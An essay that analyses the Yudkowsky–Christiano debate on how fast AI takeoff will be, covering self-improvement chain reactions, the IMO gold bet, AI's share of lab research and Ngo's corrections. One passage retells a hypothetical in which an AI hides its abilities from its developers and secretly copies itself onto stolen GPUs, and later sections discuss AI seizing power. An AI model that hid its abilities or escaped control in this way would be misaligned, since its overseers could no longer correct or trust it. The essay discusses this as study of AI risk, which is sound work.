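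Regulation has held AI back less than Yudkowsky expected, at least in software. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. That is only about a thousandth of world output, so it provides little evidence about whether regulators would let AI transform medicine or housing.

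Overall benchmark scores have risen fairly steadily. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, which is less than the one or two years Barnett saw in GPT-3.

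Individual abilities have been much harder to predict. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

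## April 2022: self-improvement and the chain reaction comparison

Alexander's April retelling on Astral Codex Ten has a separate part on recursive self-improvement, the idea that people use AI to build better AI, which is then more help in building the next one. Yudkowsky doubted that steady trends would continue once AI took over the research behind them in this way.

He introduces it with an example from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In a partly hypothetical argument, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling every 1.5 years, even after superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky asks him whether minds that run a million times as fast as ours, and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce better chips.

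Alexander calculates that the doubling time would "naively" fall to 0.000015 years, or nearly eight minutes. The correct figure is 0.0000015 years (1.5 divided by a million), or 47 seconds. The error doesn't affect his argument, since he adds that other inputs would dominate on that scale. Fast minds would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

Christiano agreed that AI improving AI would lead to runaway growth.

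### Mediocre before great

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, so people will see AI speed up research slightly, then significantly, and only later enormously. He also considered the objection that some systems might "fizzle out" after designing a few improvements while others kept finding more, and that the step between the two could be abrupt. He thought this was the same as an argument he had already answered, that general intelligence depends on crossing a single threshold.

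Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to a nuclear reactor, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. The textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines the factor, *k*, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction declines if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky said that there is a "very huge gap in output behavior" between a *k* of 0.999 and one of 1.001, so a tiny improvement in design can have an enormous effect.

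He also argued from history. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on an evolutionary scale. In AI research, he said, the equivalent gap between mediocre and great self-improvement would be a month, or possibly an hour.

Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he arrived at a month. On the arbitrary scale Alexander used for the chimpanzees, 10,000 years of evolution correspond to about 12 hours of AI research. Neither figure is very reliable, and Yudkowsky's argument relies mainly on the reactor comparison.

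Alexander quotes both arguments and says he "got a bit confused" by the reactor comparison. He objects that nothing in AI corresponds to "neutron decay", so an AI that can keep making itself smarter already counts as critical, or self-sustaining.

### How a reaction dies out without decay

Decay has little to do with reactors, because a free neutron lasts about fifteen minutes on average, far longer than neutrons stay free in a reactor. Reactors lose neutrons through leakage and absorption by other materials, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Alexander probably meant losses in general. An AI doesn't normally lose an improvement after making it, so he has a point about the comparison.

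But a chain of improvements can die out even if the AI keeps every one of them. Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky does the calculation, which is short. Suppose an AI makes one improvement, and each improvement makes *k* further ones possible on average. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. When *k* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*):

| *k* | Total improvements |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
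| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The same sum works if the improvements get smaller instead of rarer. An AI could gain one point of intelligence, then half a point, then a quarter, and so on. It would still fizzle, even if the improvements kept coming just as often, because its total gain would never exceed two points.

Alexander describes such a process himself a few paragraphs later, when he says that the easiest breakthroughs come first and the rest may be much harder. Christiano, whom Alexander quotes just before he mentions the reactor, also describes the idea plainly when he talks about systems that fizzle out.

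A reader of the transcript made a better objection. A reactor has two separate quantities, *k* and the number of neutrons. The fuel determines *k*, which stays the same whether the number of neutrons grows rapidly or dies away. The simplest models of self-improving AI have only one quantity, intelligence. The reader suggested fire as a closer comparison, since a fire either has enough heat to keep itself going or goes out.

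This is a weakness in the comparison. A more intelligent AI might notice improvements that its predecessor missed, which would raise *k*, or it might use up the easy ones, which would lower *k*. Self-improvement could therefore start with *k* at 0.9 and accelerate later, or start with *k* above 1 and stall. Predicting which will happen requires evidence about AI research, which the reactor comparison can't provide.

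### How suddenly the change would show

Yudkowsky's two numbers do lead to very different results in the end, but the difference takes a long time to appear. Here are the total improvements after a given number of rounds, starting from one:

| Rounds | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

If each round of AI development took six months, the first hundred rounds would take fifty years, and the two totals would still differ by only about 10%. Neutron generations are much shorter. In the IAEA's example, ten million pass in a second, so 10,000 take a thousandth of a second.

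Even in a reactor, growth is slow at a *k* of 1.001, because a small share of the neutrons emerges seconds late. The power takes about a minute to double. Operators raise *k* slightly above 1 whenever they start a reactor. Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that crossing 1 changes the eventual outcome, but not that the change has to be fast. A fast change requires *k* well above 1 or very short rounds.

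Human researchers also matter because they keep adding improvements of their own, much as an outside source of neutrons keeps a reactor going when *k* is below 1. The reaction settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times the strength of the source, so the AI's contribution would double the pace of progress if *k* were 0.5 and multiply it by ten if *k* were 0.9.

Suppose *k* starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year, with rounds short enough for the pace to keep up with *k*. Progress would run at 2 times the human pace, then 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times, before it ran away. This is close to what Christiano expected, and people would have years to notice. If a single invention took *k* from 0.5 to 1.1, progress would go directly from twice the human pace to running away.

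Alexander misses part of this when he compares progress to a plateau. He says that if the ground has sloped gently for a thousand miles, you need positive evidence to believe there is a huge cliff just out of sight. He is right that Yudkowsky needed to give some evidence, but the gentle slope is weaker evidence against a cliff than Alexander thinks. After a hundred rounds, multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 both produce a gentle slope, though only the 0.999 slope eventually levels off.

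Christiano returned to the subject in a forum discussion later in 2022. He thought *k* would pass 1 well before takeoff, while progress was still slow enough for people to forecast the rest from the speed of human research. He saw improving AI as one job among many and asked why AI should become good at it especially early. He guessed that AI would be superhuman at roughly 15% to 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research.

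Soares replied that his own view didn't depend much on self-improvement, since an AI could first cross some other threshold, such as the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had previously confused these thresholds, which would help explain why Alexander was puzzled, and he apologised.

### Elon Musk with a computer for a brain

Alexander replaces the reactor with a story in which Elon Musk exchanges his brain for a computer that has the same abilities but lets him read and rewrite its contents. Musk also becomes immortal and shuts himself away to study AI and tinker with his own mind. Alexander thinks Musk would eventually, "maybe", become as intelligent as any AI you might be afraid of.

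Suppose his first breakthrough takes a year and raises his IQ by one point. The next might take longer because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time because he is slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion can happen only if the second effect is stronger.

The story makes these opposing effects easy to understand and shows how much the outcome depends on them. If each breakthrough adds nine-tenths as much as the one before, Musk never gains more than ten points, however long he lives, and never becomes a superintelligence. If each adds a full point but takes twice as long as the last, he has gained six points after a century. If each adds a full point in nine-tenths of the time, then under the formula, he makes an unlimited number of breakthroughs within ten years. Physical limits would stop him at some point, but probably far above an ordinary human IQ.

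Alexander mentions research suggesting that science needs an exponentially growing number of researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate. This is evidence that ideas get harder to find, though he thinks other factors currently outweigh this in AI. He doesn't discuss the fact that discoveries in AI, unlike discoveries in chemistry, can add researchers. If a discovery halves the cost of running an AI, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers for the same money.

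He then lists three assumptions that he thinks shape Yudkowsky's position:

- If you have an AI as intelligent as Musk today, more hardware and some ordinary human progress could make it twice as intelligent tomorrow.
- An AI that much more intelligent than a human could make discoveries very quickly. Alexander imagines the mathematician Terence Tao in a world where everyone else who had ever done mathematics had an IQ of 100.
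- Humans will have gone from SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved imaginary blocks when people typed instructions, to superintelligence in under a century without becoming any cleverer. An AI should therefore be able to make a great deal of progress before it reaches the limit of its own intelligence, and by then the limit will have moved.

The assumption about hardware resembles a passage that Alexander doesn't quote. In his comments on the essay, Yudkowsky imagined somebody building a working artificial brain, then using 100 times as many GPUs to make it 100 times as large, with some of its thoughts running 10,000 times as fast. The larger brain would have more brainpower than people had spent on designing it, so it could design a smarter one. Tao and SHRDLU are Alexander's own additions.

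Alexander says these assumptions make more sense to him than talk of criticality. They explain why each round might be short, but not whether the rounds continue, which depends on *k*. If extra hardware can double an AI's intelligence overnight, takeoff could be fast without any self-improvement.

Yudkowsky also gave an example of how self-improvement might happen, which Alexander leaves out. An AI inside DeepMind is tentatively helping with a dozen experiments. Its successor works on itself and gets substantially better at it. The excited staff give it ten times as much computing power. It becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities from humans, and it secretly builds another version of itself on stolen GPUs. Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat this story as the core of his view. It is still useful because it begins with a mediocre self-improver, as Christiano predicted,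 and the important jump comes partly from people adding hardware when the results look promising.

### The replies Alexander invented

Alexander thinks Christiano would then say that even a stupid AI can contribute to research if it helps a programmer work faster, as OpenAI's coding model Codex did. In this argument, each breakthrough needs less human labour as AI gets better. The amount will fall to 0.001 hours before it reaches zero, so the final step to zero won't make much difference.

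Christiano had made nearly the same point in a section of his essay that Alexander doesn't quote. He wrote that by the time humans drop out of a process completely, they will have been making only modest improvements to its output. Alexander could have included this along with Yudkowsky's reply, in which Yudkowsky called the point largely irrelevant to his own view and a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook humans at Go.

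The claim about the final step also depends on how long the AI's share of the work takes. If a breakthrough takes 0.001 hours of human work and a month of computer time, removing the human changes almost nothing. If the AI's share takes a millionth of an hour instead, the human accounts for nearly all the delay, and removing the human speeds up the process about a thousandfold.

Alexander considers two answers Yudkowsky could give and rejects both. The first is that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking AI research, because anything able to do that much would have to be fully general and could do all of it. The second is that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days. Alexander says Yudkowsky has to assume that the terrain is "full of gaps", meaning that an AI helps a little, then further progress brings no benefit for a long time, and then superintelligence arrives.

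The answer about hours or days is fair to Yudkowsky, who had himself suggested a month or an hour. The answer about two-thirds is harder to find in his comments. His DeepMind story begins with an AI that does part of the work. He objected to the inference that partial help must come years before the dangerous kind, and that objection doesn't require partial help to be impossible.

### Interns, professors and Claude

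To show that two-thirds is possible, Alexander points to laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. This proves that a mind can do most of a research project without being able to do all of it. But the interns are human, so they already have the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thought an AI would need. Only tests of AI systems can show whether something much less general could do the same work.

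OpenAI later used Alexander's comparison as a target. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company announced it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The system does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which would be closer to the professor, by March 2028.

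Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company made this estimate in September. The figure was for August, when Claude worked under human supervision, and was up from less than 1% in February. The exact number deserves some caution because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it.

Claude has not reached two-thirds by this measure. It has done enough to suggest that AI can do part of the research rather than all or none of it, which supports Alexander. The evidence also supports Christiano, because AI gave useful but limited help with research for much longer than a month, and companies have told the public about it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the occasion to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules,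 which is the kind of warning a slow takeoff is supposed to provide.

Yudkowsky can point out that Claude's share grew at least 26-fold in six months. If it followed an S-shaped curve from 1% in February through 26% in August, it would reach two-thirds about three months after August and 99% a little over six months after that. Two estimates can't establish such a curve, and the last few per cent may be the hardest. But if the curve is roughly right, people would have months between an AI that does most of the work and one that does almost all of it, much less than Christiano's four-year doubling.

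Choosing what to investigate may be one of the harder parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic has argued that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to do this well, because people could set the direction and leave the rest to Claude.

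The share of work that AI leads also differs from its effect on progress. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. If Claude did two-thirds of the work instantly, the limit would be three times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, and working faster doesn't give researchers more of it.

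Estimates of this effect vary widely. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that overall AI progress would double if labour became about five times as fast. It put the figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight, and took Anthropic's estimate to imply about forty. If forty is right, even excellent AI researchers would speed up progress only modestly until other bottlenecks eased, but the feedback could become strong much sooner if the figure is five.

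To measure *k*, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI increases its ability to find the next one, and none of these figures measures that. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that extreme "intelligence explosion" scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It noted that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

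Christiano offered one way to test his view in the 2022 discussion. He predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with about a trillion as his middle estimate. If AI doubled the pace of research while earning very little elsewhere, that would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. AI companies' current revenue makes that outcome look unlikely. The prediction doesn't cover how quickly the second doubling would follow the first.

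## The direct Christiano–Yudkowsky exchange, the search for a bet and its outcome

Late in the April retelling, Alexander describes the night of 14 September 2021, when Christiano answered Yudkowsky directly. He spends about 400 words on the conversation and the bet that eventually came out of it. He calls the conversation "kind of disappointing" and says both men were on their best behaviour, "by which I mean boring".

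Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) didn't behave all that well in their two-hour argument. Sixteen minutes in, Christiano said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky didn't understand him, wasn't trying, or was "just saying kind of annoying stuff as a rhetorical flourish". Near midnight he called Yudkowsky's models of AI "bonkers". But Alexander is right that they spent most of the time looking for a disagreement they could test.

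### Two hours looking for a prediction

Christiano began by offering to bet on 2025. He still expected AI to speed up research gradually. He couldn't see why it would overtake humans only once it was doubling its abilities every ten seconds, rather than when it was roughly as fast as they were.

Yudkowsky didn't accept that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the income from a fixed investment. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

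Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a bet on Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He offered to bet against Christiano's forecast, on "literally anything else but that". Christiano declined because a failed product would surprise him no more than it would Yudkowsky.

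They could have solved this by each writing down probabilities for a range of incomes and scoring them later. Christiano would probably have scored badly. Doubling $10 million a year five times gives $320 million a year by 2026. If coding tools brought in 1% of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by that July, they earned about three times the income on his curve. Still, income can grow smoothly even if it grows much faster than he guessed.

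Alexander says Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up focusing on a world with hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars invested in AI. He explains that the level of investment mattered to Christiano, who thought AlphaGo could leap ahead because so few people had worked on Go, and who expected far fewer leaps in a field that had already spent trillions. Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

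But Alexander understates Yudkowsky's doubts about this world when he calls him "mildly skeptical". Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he saw regulation as the main obstacle to better aircraft, medicine and houses. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors, among other things, and doubted that every country would refuse to build them.

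Christiano also suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before the end of the world. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would sound much more like Christiano's future than his own, as long as it wasn't a recovery from a pandemic. So Alexander slightly overstates the case when he says that the two men's worlds "look the same until you are dead". They can look different earlier, but only in a way that favours Christiano, who said that Yudkowsky couldn't win such a bet "until doom".

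Christiano made one prediction on his own. He thought that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was charging about ten times what they cost to make, and that competitors would reduce this markup. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and agreed to use the chip manufacturer TSMC as the comparison. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world, and its shares rose several times as much as TSMC's. This is some evidence against his assumption that competition soon erodes a lead, though Yudkowsky had declined to predict the opposite.

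### Secrets and crowded markets

Alexander leaves out Yudkowsky's best argument against the trillion-dollar world, which Yudkowsky wrote the next afternoon. He borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who says that innovators have to believe in "secrets", things that can be known but that few people know yet. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's forecast requires that there be no such secret about how to build AGI, and that nobody spend $1 billion on the crucial method before someone else has spent $100 million on it.

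Yudkowsky admitted that AI might turn out this way, since chipmaking advances through many small improvements that everyone can see coming, but he objected to treating it as the default. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while the world was spending far more on other ways to travel, and he thought an AGI prototype could likewise come from an obscure part of a rich industry.

Christiano's doubt was about markets. He said that people at the frontier of a well-funded field have already made the easy discoveries, so he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost. A week later he added that the Wright brothers' plane had to get much better before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry as planes improved.

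This reply works well for aeroplanes, which need people to improve them. An AI that could improve itself might skip the stage where an industry forms around it. So the argument about secrets depends partly on the argument about self-improvement, and Christiano's market reasoning is weakest if a prototype can do most of its own development.

### The follow-up with Cotra

In the follow-up of 20 and 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to markets and games. Yudkowsky said he had read weeks earlier about the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property company, yet its collapse was only now causing sharp falls. He asked why, if professional traders react this late, wise investors should make the effects of AI arrive early and smoothly. Christiano noted that the market had fallen just 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky replied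 that he had meant the larger swings close to Evergrande.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made more progress when they discussed Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the usual rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano had first guessed that it was five years ahead. After allowing for better hardware and other distortions, he settled on ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

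Alexander says only that Christiano kept dismissing cases like AlphaGo because too few people had been interested in them. Christiano in fact measured AlphaGo's jump and doubled his estimate of its size during his exchange with Yudkowsky. He could still explain the jump by how little money had gone into Go, but it was now a bigger exception to his view.

Ajeya Cotra then found the disagreement the two men had spent two hours looking for. Christiano had suggested asking how long a given AI would take to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. For GPT-3, the answer is never. Cotra proposed that Yudkowsky expects this time to drop from infinite to quite short, while Christiano expects it to drop from infinite to very long and then keep falling, perhaps by half each year. Christiano said this was probably "the main important disagreement".

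Christiano expects the multiplication factor *k* to rise gradually past 1, while Yudkowsky expects it to jump. The pace of improvement takes about 6,900 rounds to grow a thousandfold if *k* is 1.001, but only ten if *k* is 2.

Cotra also weakened the argument from regulation by pointing out that Google already used machine learning to share work among its chips, and that AI could bring huge gains in chip design, manufacturing and logistics without anyone having to approve a product for the public. Yudkowsky doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, but said he could be wrong.

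She then asked what would change if humans had outdone chimpanzees mainly by having bigger brains. Yudkowsky said that would be "a pretty different world", in which intelligence would be less dangerous by default. He didn't think we live in it, because elephants' brains are three to four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could. Christiano, who believed size was the main difference, answered that elephants use their brains to run big bodies and that birds are clever with very small ones, so animals clearly don't always evolve the largest brains they could support. Neither persuaded the other, but Yudkowsky had named a fact about biology that would change his mind about AI.

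Alexander was understandably impatient with the live chat, because much of it repeats the essay and Yudkowsky's comments on it. The follow-up is less repetitive, and he left out Cotra's question about brains and her statement of the disagreement, the two passages most useful to a reader trying to choose between the views.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a testable difference in a comment thread in November 2021. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. A public "grand challenge" had called for an AI that could win a gold medal there. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms that February:

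| An AI built before the contest, in any year from 2022 to 2025, is able to | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| win gold under the challenge's time limits | under 8% | over 16% |
| solve the hardest problem | under 4% | no figure |

He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was algebra. He guessed a 20% chance of a silver or bronze medal and said one wouldn't surprise him. They staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

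The bet was a second choice, and Yudkowsky stressed that he had first named several outcomes that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the economy doubling in four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion either, at least until people had already faced the dangers of misaligned AI. He offered to bet on fast economic growth instead, giving at least a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but as before, Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

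Alexander writes that Yudkowsky thinks AI is "a little bit more likely" to win the Olympiad "before 2025" than Christiano does. The gap is only eight percentage points, but Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, and that ratio determines how strong the result is as evidence. The date is wrong, since the bet included the 2025 contest, and Christiano would have won under Alexander's wording.

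### The results of July 2025

In July 2024, systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, people had translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, models from two companies earned gold-medal scores within the time limit. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), described an experimental language model that worked in ordinary language without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, using a version of its Gemini model, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs. Both models solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold.

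Neither solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem in 2025. DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under his rule problem 3 counted as the hardest that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. They failed to solve problem 3, so he was right that year too.

In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, Christiano had explained how he would judge the main bet. There would be no partial credit, nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems, and a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. He noted that Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025", which would have allowed later attempts, but had never corrected the stricter version.

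The market's rules required only one of the two men to acknowledge success. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the market resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought the outcome "not super clear cut", because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. Yudkowsky won the bet on its written terms, but Mowshowitz's point affects how much to learn from it.

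### How far the result should move a reader

To update on a result, you multiply the odds you gave each view by how much likelier that view made the result. Yudkowsky gave gold 16% and Christiano 8%, so the odds on Yudkowsky double:

| Chance that Yudkowsky is right, before | After |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% |

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky could therefore gain much more credit than he stood to lose, as people usually can when they back the less likely outcome.

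The models won gold without solving the hardest problem. The ratio of the two men's probabilities for that exact result depends on the probability Yudkowsky would have given to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he never stated. If any AI able to solve that problem would also win gold, Christiano's figures leave 4% for gold alone. If Yudkowsky would have given the hardest problem 8%, his figures leave 8% for gold alone and the ratio is still 2. If he would have given it 12%, they leave 4% and the result favours neither man.

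A bigger difficulty is that the ratio of 2 compares two people's guesses about a mathematics contest, and neither guess follows from a theory of takeoff. One commenter suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead, which would move a reader from 50% to 51%. Christiano agreed that doubling them was unreasonable as advice to others, and moved that wording to a footnote. He pointed out that few people had invested in theorem proving, so his views about crowded fields hardly applied to it.

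Yet in the same post he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, though he would update less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is hard to reconcile with his reasons for thinking the bet uninformative. Alexander's advice to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess" is much more cautious.

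Alexander's caution seems about right for takeoff speed. The AI score on the IMO rose from 28 to 35 in a year, which looks more like steady improvement than a leap. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck, since an AI with four chances at the contest would probably get an easy set of problems at least once.

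The medal is better evidence about how soon powerful AI will come. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes forecasts in which the median date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later. Shortly before the contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also blamed his low estimate partly on tending to overrate the difficulty of tasks in his own field. He had at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. Within a week he raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any new AI.

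### "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally"

Alexander had already announced a winner of the whole debate in April 2022. His verdict was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", meaning that more people agreed with Christiano but the debate had moved opinion towards Yudkowsky. As evidence, he cited Metaculus forecasters, who put a 69% chance on Christiano's output-doubling test, down about 4% after the debate. He also cited Rafael Harth's survey of readers, in which the median moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

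Alexander calls these results similar, but they agree only on the direction of the shift. Harth's respondents started in the exact middle and ended on Yudkowsky's side, so by that measure Yudkowsky also won absolutely, and only the Metaculus result supports "Paul absolutely".

The 69% is also almost the same as Christiano's own estimate. Alexander mentions that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, which leaves about 67% for a slow one. The forecasters were therefore about as uncertain as Christiano, and still gave about a third of their probability to the outcomes he considered less likely. If the 4% means percentage points, the fall from 73% to 69% reduced the odds from 2.7:1 to 2.2:1, a small change that other news could have caused.

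Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and they forecast whether world output would double in a certain way, not whose arguments were better. They also had little reason to forecast the outcome Yudkowsky expected, because someone who thinks everyone will die before the question resolves gains nothing from being right. Anyone playing for points should therefore give more weight to outcomes in which people survive. This biases the forecast towards Christiano, though the bias may be small, since many users simply report what they believe.

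Alexander doesn't say how many people answered Harth's survey or how Harth found them. The respondents had presumably followed the debate, so they are unlikely to resemble AI researchers or the public. The order of the published transcript may also have favoured Yudkowsky, because it opens with more than four hours of his objections to an essay whose author hadn't yet joined the conversation. The two-point move doesn't show whether a good argument, a forceful style or the order of the text persuaded these readers.

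Alexander ends with a comment by Raemon, who thought Christiano's world might be the more frightening one. Raemon argued that if AI transforms the world gradually, nobody can plan a pivotal act on the assumption that the world will look the same when they carry it out. Ordinary, badly behaved systems might also kill everyone before a self-improving one appears, and even if people dealt with those systems, they would still need a plan for the self-improving kind.

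## Whether the participants recognised their positions, and how readers reused the retellings

Yudkowsky answered a question for Alexander's January retelling, and Ngo explained in a public comment what Alexander had got wrong in it. Christiano gave Alexander a probability, which Alexander added to the April retelling.

### Ngo's corrections

Alexander made Ngo's reply his comment of the week in *Open Thread 208*, a discussion post dated 24 January 2022, and wrote that it "helpfully corrects" parts of his account. He reprinted two of Ngo's points and linked to the full comment.

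The first point concerned Eric Drexler, whose argument Alexander had used to introduce Ngo's. Drexler's framework, Comprehensive AI Services, relies on many separate systems that each do a bounded job, and Drexler claims that combining them doesn't produce a dangerous agent. For example, one program might propose experiments while another runs the laboratory, and neither would have a plan for the whole project. Ngo instead expects AGIs to be unified, with one system doing all of this.

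Drexler's kind of safety depends on developers choosing to build modular systems, while Ngo's depends on what training happens to produce inside a single system. The companies that built today's leading general models mostly chose single systems, so Drexler's argument gives little reason to think those models are safe, though Ngo's could still be right.

The correction also means that the argument Alexander gave up was mainly Drexler's. In the January retelling, Alexander wrote a speech for "Eric and Richard" together, asking why people shouldn't just stick to tool AIs, and said Yudkowsky had talked him out of the argument. Ngo was a poor choice to speak for Drexler's framework, because he had already criticised it, and his comment links to that criticism.

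Ngo's second point was about the hypothetical planner, the system that outputs plans for imaginary situations. Alexander had described it as an AI that "doesn't realize the universe exists, or something to that effect". According to *Open Thread 208*, Ngo preferred to say that a non-agentic AI is very good at pattern-matching but "lacks a well-developed motivational system".

An AI could know a great deal about our universe, including that people can switch it off, and have no motive to stop them. If its safety depends on ignorance, anyone can remove that safety by describing the real world to it, as Yudkowsky did in his thought experiment. Giving it a motive by accident is harder. Yudkowsky would still object, because he thinks a sufficiently powerful plan is dangerous whatever the planner wants, but that argument is harder to win. Alexander gave Ngo the weaker position, that ignorance keeps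 the AI safe, which made Yudkowsky's reply look more decisive than it was.

Ngo's word "pattern-matching" then caused confusion. In the January retelling, Alexander had used "memorized shallow patterns" for what current AIs have *instead* of understanding. In a forum discussion of the dialogue, a reader who had seen Ngo's comment asked whether he was contrasting general AI with basic, narrow, dumb AI. Ngo answered that he had meant the part of general intelligence that doesn't require agency. He could see why the word was confusing, and edited his comment on the blog.

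In the same discussion he restated his hope in terms of comparative advantage. He hoped an AI that does groundbreaking science would have a much larger advantage over humans in science than in taking over the world, though he didn't expect it to be narrow by the standards of the time.

His example was to imagine watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. They wouldn't have, because human intelligence is general but better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Another commenter objected that people might have been slow to solve it because few were interested. A fairer test would compare histories in which humanity's main goal was mathematics with histories in which it was conquest. The objection is good, because the order in which people did two things doesn't show which was harder.

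Ngo also acknowledged a limit to his argument. An AI that is a hundred times as good as people at science and five times as good at seizing power has a comparative disadvantage at seizing power, but could still seize it. Ngo expected AIs to reach that stage eventually. He was asking whether the *first* AI able to carry out a pivotal act would already have reached it, and he thought Yudkowsky said yes because Yudkowsky saw intelligence and agency as very strongly linked.

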